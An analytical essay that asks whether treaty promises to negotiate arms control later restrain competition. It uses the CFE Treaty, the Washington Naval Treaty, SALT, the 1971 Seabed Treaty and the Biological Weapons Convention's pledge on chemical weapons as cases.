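# Promises to Negotiate Arms Control Later: Do They Restrain Competition or Postpone It?

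## What a promise to negotiate later is

A promise to negotiate later is a clause or decision that commits states to hold talks on limits they have not yet agreed. Arms control treaties often contain one because negotiators can usually settle part of a question, such as a ban or cap on one weapon, well before they can settle the rest. For example, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed on 19 November 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, but not soldiers. Under Article XVIII, which appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, the parties "shall continue the negotiations on conventional armed forces with the same Mandate", and one aim of those talks was to limit personnel.

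As of 20 November, Article XVIII required a government to keep negotiating, including on troop numbers. It did not require the government to send any soldiers home or accept the figure others proposed, and it did not forbid recruiting more. The parties closed that last gap in a separate declaration dated the same day as the treaty. Overheid.nl (1992), a Dutch government site, carries a later text in which they confirmed their commitment not to increase their authorised peacetime strength "during the period of the negotiations".

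### From a wish to a freeze

Promises to negotiate later differ in strength. A rough measure is how much a government must do, or stop doing, before the talks produce anything.

In 1899 the delegates to a peace conference at The Hague banned a few things outright, among them dropping explosives from balloons. But they adopted only a "wish" that governments "may examine the possibility of an agreement" on the size of armies, navies and war budgets, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Final Act Of the International Peace Conference*. They voted a similar wish about new types of rifle and naval gun. A government that ignored these wishes would have broken no undertaking. When a second Hague conference passed another resolution on limiting armaments in August 1907, French newspapers called it "merely a piece of international politeness" and the German press laughed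 at it, according to a press cable in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand.

A duty to consider changes requires states to meet, but not to change anything. Five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922. Article XXI, as printed in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), committed the United States to arrange a conference after the treaty had run for eight years, "to consider what changes, if any," new technology had made necessary. Because of the words "if any", a delegation could attend, decide that nothing needed changing, and still have kept its word. The same article let any of the five call the others to a conference if a change of circumstances affected its naval defence. This is an early example of a trigger, an event that starts a duty to negotiate.

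A duty to negotiate in good faith is stronger still. In law, it requires a state to take part seriously and be willing to change its position, but not to reach an agreement. The parties to the 1971 treaty on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor "undertake to continue negotiations in good faith" (NTI, *Seabed Treaty*, 1971). Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and Article IX of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention are promises of the same type. A state can breach such a promise, for instance by refusing to meet at all, but it is hard to prove that a state attending the talks is not negotiating seriously.

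Adding a date helps with that, because everyone then knows when to check. Under Article XVIII, paragraph 3, of the CFE Treaty, the parties "shall seek to conclude these negotiations no later than" a European security meeting due in Helsinki in 1992. A flat duty to conclude them would be stronger than a duty to "seek" to, but no state can guarantee that the others will agree, so drafters tend to promise the effort. The negotiations succeeded, and the follow-on agreement on troop numbers was signed in Helsinki on 10 July 1992, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' site. The agreement's opening lines, also on that site, cite the Article XVIII obligation and its deadline.

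The strongest promises come with an interim limit, a freeze or cap that applies while the promised talks go on. A government that makes such a promise has to change its behaviour even if the talks fail. The CFE states' pledge on personnel was one example. A better-known one is the 1972 Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022) describes it, the agreement froze land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles at existing levels for five years, with a second round of talks to follow. The CFE pledge lasted as long as the negotiations did, while the SALT freeze was set to expire whether or not the two sides had agreed on a successor.

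### Clauses that look like promises

Several other devices sit close to these in treaty texts, and it is easy to credit them with more than they contain.

A review clause provides for periodic review conferences at which the parties examine how a treaty is working. Article XXI of the CFE Treaty set the first conference for 46 months after entry into force, with another every five years. The seabed treaty's review conference had to take account of "any relevant technological developments". A review covers what states have already agreed. The parties may use the occasion to start talks on something new, but they can also do no more than read the reports and issue a final document. The Washington treaty's Article XXI is a borderline case because it promised a review of existing limits, with new technology as the reason for holding it.

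A moratorium stops an activity for a set time and needs no talks. With some listed exceptions, the Washington powers could not begin building new capital ships (battleships or battlecruisers) for ten years from 12 November 1921. That rule did not depend on any plan to meet again. An interim limit, by contrast, is meant to hold things steady for a negotiation.

Another form is the framework convention, a general treaty to which states attach separate protocols, each on its own subject. The most relevant example here is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in October 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It came with three protocols and had five by November 2003, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2004). The protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers,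 among other weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The United Nations treaty collection lists 128 parties. Article 8 allows a conference of the parties to consider "any proposal for additional protocols" on weapons not yet covered (English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1984). States that joined the CCW in the 1980s therefore did not promise to negotiate about any particular future weapon, and a promise on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) could come only from a later decision.

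### Restraint, postponement and displacement

A promise to negotiate arms control later restrains competition if states build, test or deploy less than they would have without it. It only postpones the dispute if states keep building as they would have anyway. It displaces competition if states shift their efforts from what a treaty limits to what it leaves open.

Displacement is the easiest to mistake for success, because the capped quantity really does stop growing. SALT froze missile launchers but did not restrict fitting one missile with several separately aimed warheads, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* describes a large and continuing growth in warheads as the result. The Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but it limited only the size (10,000 tons) and guns (8 inches) of other warships, not their number. When the five powers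 deposited their ratifications in August 1923, France's representative put on record that the agreed ratios could not extend to other categories of ship. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) argues that arms control agreements typically "merely shift that competition into other uncontrolled areas". Two well-known treaties do not establish that this is typical, but they do show that assessing a cap requires checking the weapons it leaves out as well as those it covers.

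All of these definitions depend on what states would have built without the promise, which nobody can observe. Comparing plans before a treaty with fleets after it is the obvious substitute, but it can mislead badly. President Woodrow Wilson proposed in 1919 to add more than 50 first-line ships to the American navy, and in 1922 the Washington powers agreed to abandon their capital ship programmes. But a history by the U.S. Navy recounts that voters had already rejected Wilson's agenda, including naval expansion, before his successor's government convened the conference in 1921. Some of those ships would probably never have been built even without the treaty. Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old, needs the same scrutiny before anyone counts it as tonnage avoided, since Costlow dates that decision to before the First World War.

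While negotiators worked on the CFE Treaty, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, Germany unified and Moscow decided to withdraw its forces. The encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty* concludes that the treaty set down a new reality that "probably would have emerged in any case". If that is right, these changes may also have made the promise about troop numbers easy to keep. The parties kept it within the deadline, but that does not show that the promise changed what they did.

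There is a further trap. Most of these promises arrive in the same document as a ban or a cap, and the two have separate effects. If battleship building fell after 1922, the credit belongs first to the tonnage limits and the ten-year moratorium, and only what is left over could belong to the prospect of another conference. To judge the promise one has to imagine the same treaty with that clause struck out. (Or, if the clause was the price of some government's signature, no treaty at all. The right comparison depends on the bargaining, which is one reason these arguments are hard to settle.)

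Three kinds of evidence bear on the counterfactual. Budgets show whether and when funding for a weapon fell, but funding falls for many reasons. The programmes a government cancelled or began are more informative, especially their dates. The talks had little to do with a cancellation that came before them, and a new programme just outside the limits suggests displacement. Internal records, such as cabinet minutes and staff papers, are the best evidence because they can show why officials dropped or kept a weapon, but for recent cases most are still closed.

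### Where the talks happen

The value of a promise to negotiate later depends heavily on the forum where states negotiate. The standing forum is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose rules open it to the nuclear-weapon states and 60 others (Conference on Disarmament, 2022). The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers only conventional weapons, and its parties hold a review conference every five years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

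Both work by consensus, which means any one participating state can block a decision. The CFE Treaty defines consensus, for its own consultative body, as "the absence of any objection by any representative of a State Party". Silence therefore counts as assent. In the Conference on Disarmament the rule covers procedure as well as substance. Members must adopt an agenda and a programme of work every year, so any one of them can prevent a negotiation from starting without arguing against its subject. Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament*, a page by a group that monitors these meetings, reports that no programme of activity had moved forward there since the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996. The members once agreed on a mandate to negotiate an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, but then could not set up the committee to do it.

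Consensus also shapes the wording of the promises. At the CCW's seventh review conference, in November 2026, most states wanted a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate for further work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on "develop". On the scale from wish to freeze, the mandate falls between a duty to consider and an express duty to negotiate.

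### Where the views part

Reactions to that mandate showed a disagreement that recurs throughout the history of such promises. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" that kept a binding treaty possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. People who think that promises restrain competition argue that a promise to talk keeps a subject on the agenda and gives a government more to lose if it races ahead in the meantime. Sceptics answer that governments sign the promise instead of a limit, and that the weapons arrive during the talks. An intermediate view is that the outcome depends on the drafting, because a date, an interim limit or a trigger may restrain competition where a bare promise cannot.

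Much of the disagreement is about whether any state wanted the weapon in the first place. Years without competition after a treaty are strong evidence that it worked if several states had plans for the weapon, but very little evidence if none did.

People also disagree about enforcement. It is easy to check whether a state attends talks, but hard to check whether it bargains sincerely. States have often accepted agreements with little checking of any kind. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. That figure covers whole agreements rather than promises to negotiate, but a duty to bargain sincerely is unlikely to be policed better than the rest of a treaty.

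States can keep developing weapons during talks or while waiting for them to begin. The opening of SALT slipped by about a year, from autumn 1968 to late autumn 1969, and in that year the United States successfully tested its multiple-warhead missiles. *SALT Treaties* attributes the absence of any limit on these missiles to the delay. Defenders of promises can reply that this is an argument for an interim limit, and it may be, but states willing to accept one are often already close to agreement.

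The remaining dispute is about speed. The naval powers of 1922 thought it reasonable to wait eight years before reviewing new technology. Wan and colleagues describe military AI as "improving faster than any diplomatic process can track", and if they are even roughly right, a wait that was tolerable for battleships could outlast several generations of military AI. CCW members had already discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade when they gave themselves another two years.

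## The seabed treaty of 1971 and what followed it

The 1971 seabed treaty banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor and promised talks on other weapons there. The ban is still in force, but the talks have never produced a second agreement. The American side is unusually easy to follow because the State Department has published many of the memoranda and telegrams in which officials worked out what they could concede. The sources for the Soviet side are drafts, speeches and American guesses about the reasons for them.

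### Two drafts, two months apart

In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to consider the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Interest in its resources was growing, and so was the fear that states would put military installations there, including some that could launch nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *The problem of the prevention of an arms race on the sea-bed*, the Assembly mainly wanted an international regime under which every country would benefit from the resources and nobody would use the area for military purposes.

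The military questions went to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, according to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' site. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired that committee, and both wanted to keep the subject there, away from the larger seabed committee that the Assembly had created. Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave one reason in *Talking Points for Discussion of Seabeds Treaty with Secretary Laird* (1969). He warned that the Geneva committee needed a success, or the "impatient and excluded majority" at the United Nations might challenge a forum that the two powers controlled. Both governments therefore had a motive, largely unrelated to the ocean floor, for producing a treaty.

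The seabed was also the easiest subject on which to reach agreement. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Smith (1969) told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, on 12 March that the seabed was the only item before the committee "that appears to be negotiable".

Six days later the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty that banned every military use of the seabed more than 12 miles from a coast and opened all installations there to reciprocal inspection by other parties. The American draft of 22 May banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones, starting three miles out. Its timing was partly a matter of publicity. *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) stressed the need to present a draft before the session ended, to draw attention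 away from the Soviet one.

### What the United States wanted to keep

The Soviet draft would have banned the submarine-detection equipment that the United States had fixed to the ocean floor. American officials considered it essential to the country's defence, according to FAS. In public they relied on a second argument, that nobody could verify complete demilitarisation.

Within the government, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted no inspection article in the treaty. They gave their views on 22 April 1969 in a paper that Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, forwarded to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird. The United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, they wrote, and the Soviets were believed to have "little or nothing" there to inspect. An inspection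 right would therefore mostly have helped Moscow ask about American equipment. Ware acknowledged that this position reversed the department's long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection.

It was also diplomatically awkward. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, which briefed Kissinger for a meeting on 25 April, pointed out that the United States would be asking for less inspection than the Soviets were prepared to accept.

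The Joint Chiefs opposed any seabed treaty, but their staff expected to lose that argument, so they also listed the terms that would do the least harm. They wanted the ban to cover only fixed weapons, so that the United States could still deploy systems that moved along the bottom. Keeny and Halperin predicted that if the United States opened with a ban on fixed weapons alone, it would almost certainly end up banning mobile ones too, and in return the Soviet Union would stop asking for a ban on other military activities. That is close to what happened over the next six months.

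### How the promise got into the treaty

On 19 August 1969 the Soviet Union dropped its proposal to ban all military activities on the seabed. Its new draft covered only weapons of mass destruction, and it instead proposed a preamble calling for further negotiations toward the broader ban.

Smith advised that the Soviets "need some reference to their previous position as a face-saver" and that most other governments would support them. But he also wanted to "take the sting out of this" by putting the further talks in the context of general and complete disarmament, meaning the near-total disarmament of every state. Officials knew that goal was remote. According to a study for the Geneva session, sent to Kissinger with Smith's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, only partial measures had realistic prospects, and governments seldom admitted this in public.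 Tying talks about the seabed to general disarmament would in practice have meant that nobody had to hold them soon.

The American counter-draft of 11 September followed his advice. The State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969) explained to NATO allies that the counter-draft cut two paragraphs of the Soviet preamble and added a statement of determination to keep negotiating toward general disarmament. The official justification was that the NPT had similar wording. The Americans also agreed to drop their own May draft's article on a review conference.

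On 7 October the two governments presented a joint draft that restored the Soviets' paragraph. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, described the draft as a first stage. The Geneva committee had just enlarged and become the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. According to its *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969), Roshchin said that the draft would settle "at this stage the most important part of the problem" and that the parties would continue negotiations on further measures to exclude the seabed from the arms race. The American delegate, James Leonard, spoke next. He went through the articles at some length and explained which activities would remain legal, but did not mention the promise to continue negotiating.

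Other governments wanted something firmer. When the UN's seabed committee discussed the draft, some delegations called for further negotiations to widen the ban and pointed to a Swedish suggestion for an additional article on the subject, according to a 1969 UN report. Canada's delegate in Geneva objected that the draft had no provision for review and gave the nuclear powers a veto over amendments.

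The two powers conceded both of Canada's points in a revised draft of 30 October 1969. Another revision, in April 1970, included changes that Argentina, Canada and Mexico had proposed, according to the State Department's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970). But the promise of further talks on the seabed was still only in the preamble of the text that the American mission cabled home (State Department, *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*), and Article V dealt with amendments.

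The drafters moved the promise from the preamble to the articles between 23 April, when the committee received that draft, and 7 December 1970, when the General Assembly approved the final text. In the treaty as NTI reproduces it, the promise is a new Article V, with the words "in good faith" added, and the preamble keeps only the vaguer promise about general disarmament. This was a gain for the governments that had asked for it, because a treaty's obligations are in its articles, while the preamble only states its purposes.

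The promise became slightly weaker between the April preamble and Article V. The preamble referred to further measures leading to the "exclusion" of the seabed from the arms race, while Article V refers to measures "for the prevention of an arms race" there. A government with listening equipment on the ocean floor could plausibly say that there was no race to prevent. The new article also set no deadline, named no forum and required no freeze in the meantime.

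The promise in Article V seems to have played only a small part in Moscow's acceptance of the narrow ban. The Soviet co-chairman made his government's consent conditional on a 12-mile coastal zone instead of the American three-mile zone, and the United States gave way. The promise mattered more to the non-nuclear states. FAS explains Article V as a response to the feeling that work on a more comprehensive agreement should continue. The Assembly then approved the treaty by 104 votes to 2, with El Salvador and Peru against and Ecuador and France abstaining. Even Malta raised no difficulty at first. Yost reported in *Telegram 2766 From the Mission to the United Nations* that when Canada's ambassador asked Pardo to co-sponsor the resolution commending the treaty, Pardo asked where various clauses came from but stated no objection. The treaty would probably have won a majority that size without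 Article V, though the states voting for it might have been less willing.

Some of the governments that accepted the narrow ban had already attached a condition to widening it. At the committee's next meeting after the joint draft appeared, Italy's delegate said that his country could accept the 12-mile limit only for weapons of mass destruction, and would have to reconsider the whole question of limits if a later agreement covered other weapons. The Netherlands agreed with him. This is a general difficulty with promising to extend a treaty later. The parties settle the secondary terms, such as zones and inspection, to suit the narrow ban, and a wider ban reopens them.

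### What the treaty leaves open

Leonard gave his October 1969 speech to put the American interpretation on record, so it is still a good guide to the treaty's limits. The speech and the final text together give roughly the following division for the seabed beyond 12 miles.

| Object | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|
| Nuclear mine anchored to the bottom | Banned |
| Launcher or store specifically designed for weapons of mass destruction | Banned, even if it could also handle conventional weapons |
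| Nuclear-armed vehicle that can only crawl along the bottom | Probably banned |
| Nuclear-armed submarine, even at anchor or resting on the bottom | Allowed |
| Conventional mine or torpedo launcher | Allowed |
| Submarine-detection equipment and other sensors | Allowed |

The ban probably covers vehicles that crawl along the seabed, but the Americans avoided saying so openly. They agreed to delete the word "fixed" from the ban provided that everyone treated submersibles like any other ship. The State Department then told its missions that vehicles which could move only in contact with the seabed did not count as submersibles, but that diplomats should say so only if asked. In Geneva, Leonard referred to "vehicles which can navigate in the water above the sea-bed" and left his listeners to infer that crawling vehicles were not included.

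Undersea drones fall under the same reasoning. The treaty does not distinguish between vehicles with and without a crew. A drone with conventional weapons is outside the ban whether it swims, crawls or sits on the bottom for a year. One that carries a nuclear weapon and can swim looks, on Leonard's interpretation, like a small submarine, so it would be legal even while parked on the ocean floor. That is an awkward result for a treaty meant to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, and it comes from an exemption that the negotiators wrote with large crewed submarines in mind. (Closer to shore the rules are looser still. Within 12 miles of its own coast a state may put whatever it likes on the bottom, as far as this treaty goes.)

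The treaty's verification provisions are also limited. Parties may observe each other's activities from outside, and if doubts remain, they consult, cooperate on further checks and can then go to the UN Security Council. Leonard told the committee that the draft gave no right of access to installations and imposed no duty to disclose permitted activities. The Americans argued that this was enough for a ban on nuclear launchers, since such structures would be large, hard to install in secret and not worth building in small numbers. The argument is much weaker for small sensors or drones, so a second agreement covering them would have needed far more intrusive inspection, which the Joint Chiefs had wanted to avoid in 1969.

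The treaty did not displace anyone's effort from nuclear launchers into sensors. The United States already had its detection equipment on the seabed before the talks began, and it negotiated to keep it.

### Three reviews of an unkept promise

The treaty entered into force on 18 May 1972 and required one review conference five years later. After that, a majority of the parties attending could decide whether and when to hold another, so a single government could not block the next conference as it could have under the consensus rule.

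The parties met in Geneva in June 1977, September 1983 and September 1989. According to a list of documents kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Sweden, which had asked for the additional article in 1969, proposed wording for the first conference's final declaration, and West Germany also made a proposal there. The conference concluded that the treaty's first five years had shown it to be effective, but produced no new limit on military use of the seabed.

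The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in December 1982, gave the second conference an obvious opening to pursue complete demilitarisation of the seabed. It says that the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction is open "exclusively for peaceful purposes". One delegate argued in 1983 that states could use the area for purely peaceful ends only if it was completely demilitarised first, which was essentially what the Soviet draft of 1969 had proposed. But the convention does not define peaceful purposes, and governments disagreed about whether listening devices were compatible with them. The conference called the seabed treaty important and effective and left its text unchanged.

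In 1989 the parties confirmed that they had not put weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond the coastal zone and did not intend to. They also reaffirmed their commitment to "continue negotiations in good faith" on further measures, according to a draft United Nations resolution from that autumn. That commitment, in Article V, had then been in force for 17 years. The UN General Assembly's *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1989) records that the Assembly adopted its resolution on the conference without a vote on 15 December. The parties had agreed to meet again no earlier than 1996 but set no date, and they have not held a fourth conference.

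Procedure explains little of this. Once a majority of the parties accepts an amendment, it takes effect for the states that have accepted it, so supporters of a wider ban could have adopted one without the United States. But it would not have bound the United States, whose installations were the main reason for wanting it. The United States had objected in 1969 that the listening systems were essential and that nobody could verify a broad ban. A conference of diplomats every six years could not remove either objection.

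Some direct evidence shows how American officials regarded promises like this one. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground contained a pledge to keep negotiating a complete ban. The study that Smith sent to Kissinger before the March 1969 session examined whether the United States should keep publicly supporting a complete ban. One argument in favour was that a low-key restatement of the existing position "would not trigger negotiations" and would leave the United States free to test. According to the study, difficult technical questions would let Washington control the pace of any talks that did start.

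These arguments appeared in an issues paper that also set out the case against them, so they do not establish what the president decided. They concern testing rather than the seabed, but they came from a study that several government bodies wrote together to prepare the American position for the same committee. The paper also gives defenders of promises some support. It argued that the United States could not easily abandon its support for a complete test ban, because it had gone on record in 1963 and opponents of the NPT would exploit a reversal. So the pledge constrained what American officials could say in public much more than what they tested.

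### Did anyone want the weapon?

The favourable reading of the seabed treaty rests on the ban. Governments acted before anyone had deployed the banned weapons, when they had little to lose by giving them up. President Nixon said in March 1969 that such an agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Roshchin likewise argued in October that it is much harder to stop an arms race under way than to keep one out of a new environment. In 1989 the parties reported that none of them had broken the ban. On this view, the failure of Article V is disappointing but does not diminish what the treaty achieved.

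Critics were unimpressed from the start. Time's *Armaments Hands Beneath the Sea* judged in October 1969 that the draft hardly ranked with the test ban of 1963 or the NPT, and noted that it would not restrict missile submarines. According to a United Nations record, one speaker in the General Assembly that autumn complained that the Geneva committee had spent a major part of its session on the seabed and barely touched the nuclear disarmament measures that Article VI of the NPT called for. Roshchin had presented the seabed draft as proof that the superpowers were carrying out Article VI. If the speaker was right, the superpowers were using an easy agreement to discharge a promise about a much harder subject. NZPA-Reuter's *Main Achievement Is Seabed Treaty* (1970) reported that the treaty was the main accomplishment of the committee's 1970 session.

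Which reading is better depends largely on whether either superpower would have put nuclear weapons on the seabed without the treaty. The best evidence is the Joint Chiefs' paper of April 1969, which Ware forwarded. Because they were trying to stop the treaty and the paper was secret, the Chiefs had the strongest reason of any officials to mention an existing programme. They wrote that their main concern was the risk to nuclear programmes the United States might want in future, not to any it already had. They added that it was premature to decide whether the country should put weapons on the seabed, although such a requirement "is a possibility".

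The Chiefs said they had no programme at stake, so the treaty did not cancel one they were already running. That largely settles the short-term question. Elsewhere in the government, Keeny and Halperin told Kissinger that none of the disputed points, including whether to ban mobile weapons, was "of overriding importance", which suggests that nobody urgently wanted such weapons.

The answer is less certain for the Soviet Union. The Chiefs thought a seabed ban clearly favored Moscow, because the Soviet Union had more room to deploy missiles on land and relatively limited access to the deep oceans. If they were right, the Soviet Union had less reason than the United States to build seabed weapons. But this assessment came from an adversary's officials, who were arguing against the treaty.

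The paper cannot settle whether anyone would have started a programme later, in the 1970s or 1980s, if the seabed had stayed open. The Chiefs wanted to keep the option so that they could exploit an American technological lead and offset the Soviet advantage on land. This is only weak evidence that a programme would have followed, because military staffs object to losing almost any option. A later programme is less likely because both countries already had missile submarines, which could hide nuclear weapons at sea and could move. The ban probably prevented little, but it may have ruled out weapons that would have been difficult to ban later.

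The seabed case also shows a selection problem in the whole record of preventive bans. Smith pushed the subject in March 1969 because it was the one item that looked negotiable, and it looked negotiable largely because no government had much invested in the weapon. If diplomats usually choose subjects this way, they will mostly ban weapons that states did not badly want, and the bans will hold for that reason. A long list of unbroken preventive bans would then be little evidence of how such a ban would fare against a weapon that several states were racing to build.

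Article V faced something like that harder test because it concerned military activities that at least one superpower already valued, above all submarine detection. In 1969 the United States conceded nothing on those activities beyond a promise to keep talking, and the later reviews did not change that position. In the seabed case, the promise postponed the question, though the ban may have provided a little restraint.

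## The view that such promises restrain competition

In 1972, a year after the seabed treaty, states signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which included a similar promise, this time to continue negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. They signed that ban almost 21 years later. People who think promises to negotiate restrain competition base much of their argument on this sequence.

Supporters of this view see a first treaty as a stage in a process. Governments ban what they can agree on now, record that the rest is unfinished, and keep meeting until they can finish it. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a report by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, finds that each of six treaties, including the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, followed a less restrictive agreement. For example, the 1980 protocol on landmines did not ban anti-personnel mines and at first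 looked like a failure, but a full ban followed in 1997. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also describe arms control as "path dependent" and think the landmine ban probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The list contains only treaties that were concluded, so it could not include a first step that nobody followed up, such as the seabed treaty. A weak agreement can also come before a strong one without helping to bring it about. Judging the view requires knowing how a promise would change what governments do.

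### Five ways a promise might work

A promise to negotiate later can help get a narrow ban signed. Governments that want a wide ban fear that nobody will return to the remaining weapons once they have accepted less, while governments that want to keep those weapons fear conceding them by implication. The promise reassures the first group, and the second gives up very little because it has agreed only to talk.

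The promise can also give a subject a permanent forum. Once a committee has chemical weapons on its yearly agenda, diplomats assigned to the talks and a draft to work from, a new government inherits the talks and has to take a visible step to end them. Without a committee, someone would first have to start them.

If the treaty provides for review conferences, governments that obstruct the promised talks have to explain themselves there. The only penalty is embarrassment. Three review conferences of the Seabed Treaty did not change the position of the United States, but embarrassment may influence a government that wants a reputation for supporting disarmament.

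An expected ban also lowers the value of investing in the weapon. A nerve gas factory takes years to build, so a legislature that expects a ban within five years has a reason to refuse to fund it. Project Ploughshares makes the related claim that negotiating humanitarian limits can lower the military value governments see in a weapon. The prospect of a ban discourages investment only if the ban looks likely, and even then it can speed up construction, because officials may hurry to finish before the ban takes effect.

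Finally, experts can use the waiting time to work out verification. They can define the banned items, agree on what inspectors may see and test the procedures, so that a text is ready when governments are willing to negotiate.

While the talks go on, a government would build less only because it feared embarrassment at reviews or because investing in weapons that may be banned is worth less. A signed first ban, a standing committee and tested inspection procedures make a second ban more likely, but they don't restrain competition in the remaining weapons until there is a second ban.

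### The bargain of 1972

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, and in September the Soviet Union and its allies proposed one on both biological and chemical weapons. The Soviet representative warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The United States backed Britain. It argued that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and that many states kept them as a deterrent, so those states would want reliable assurance that others were giving them up before doing so themselves. Biological weapons were an easier subject, and President Nixon renounced them unilaterally that November.

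When the Soviet Union and its allies accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, many governments feared that a chemical ban would never follow. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the UN disarmament research institute's guide to the talks up to the end of 1989, attributes the treaty's strong commitments to this fear. In the preamble, the parties called the treaty "a first possible step" towards a chemical ban. In Article IX, each undertook "to continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on one. Article XII provided for a review conference after five years to check, among other things, whether the chemical negotiations were going ahead.

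Like the seabed promise, Article IX had no deadline or freeze. But it was more specific because it named the weapon and put the talks under review.

This is good evidence that a promise can help get a narrow ban signed. The General Assembly commended the treaty by 110 votes to none, so no government that had wanted both bans at once voted against it. China, which had stayed out of the negotiations, called the treaty a "sham" and criticised it for not banning chemical weapons.

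### Two decades of talks and weapons

The talks made little progress in their first eight years. The Geneva committee discussed chemical weapons only in plenary meetings and informal consultations, and UNIDIR judges that states did not pursue the subject systematically or with enough determination. The Soviet bloc submitted a draft treaty in 1972, Japan in 1974 and Britain in 1976. The main dispute was over inspection. Western governments wanted a mandatory right to inspect on site, while the Soviet bloc wanted each state to rely mostly on its own means of checking.

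The two superpowers tried to reach an agreement on chemical weapons between themselves from 1976, but gave up in 1980 as their relations deteriorated. In March of that year, the Geneva committee set up a working group on chemical weapons. The group kept meeting after the bilateral talks ended, as supporters of a standing forum would predict.

Meanwhile both superpowers kept large stockpiles. The United States had stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, three years before Article IX, so the promise cannot have been the reason. The Soviet Union, by its own account, stopped only in 1987. Under the eventual ban, the United States declared 28,577 metric tons and Russia 40,000, according to a history of the ban by Paul Walker for the Arms Control Association.

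The United States then resumed producing chemical weapons. In 1973 the US Army had announced plans for binary weapons, which carry two less toxic chemicals that mix into a nerve agent on the way to the target. Congress refused to pay for them in the mid-1970s and again in the early 1980s, but approved the money in June 1985. Final assembly of the first artillery shells began in December 1987.

Congress allowed the army to assemble the weapons only if, among other conditions, states had not yet concluded the chemical ban. It therefore tied a production decision directly to a future treaty, although this condition did not prevent assembly while the talks continued.

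By 1989 the prospect of a ban was also having the opposite effect. The binary programme was behind schedule, and some American officials feared that the treaty would come before the United States had built its planned stock. According to UNIDIR, the administration reportedly decided that September to seek the right to keep producing the weapons after the treaty took effect. In December President George H. W. Bush reportedly offered to drop the idea if Moscow accepted his proposals for destroying existing stocks.

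France is the clearest example of what pressure in a negotiating forum can achieve. Its defence plan for 1987–92 included a chemical weapons capability, and its foreign minister told the Conference on Disarmament in February 1987 that the talks could not amount to a moratorium for France or anyone else. France also proposed letting every party keep or acquire a "security stockpile" of 1,000 to 2,000 tons during the ten years set for destroying other stocks. Almost every other delegation objected, and President Mitterrand withdrew the plan in September 1988.

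The objections changed what France asked for in the treaty, but France still reserved the right to produce chemical weapons until the treaty took effect. (Its foreign minister wrote in 1989 that it was doing research and did not intend to go further "in view of present circumstances". That may be restraint, but he did not credit the talks with it.)

The promise did not prevent Iraq from using chemical weapons on a large scale against Iranian troops from 1984, and later against Kurdish civilians. Iraq was breaking the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons in war, so a promise by states to keep negotiating was unlikely to stop it. UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks in eight reports, but the Security Council did not pass a resolution condemning them until May 1988.

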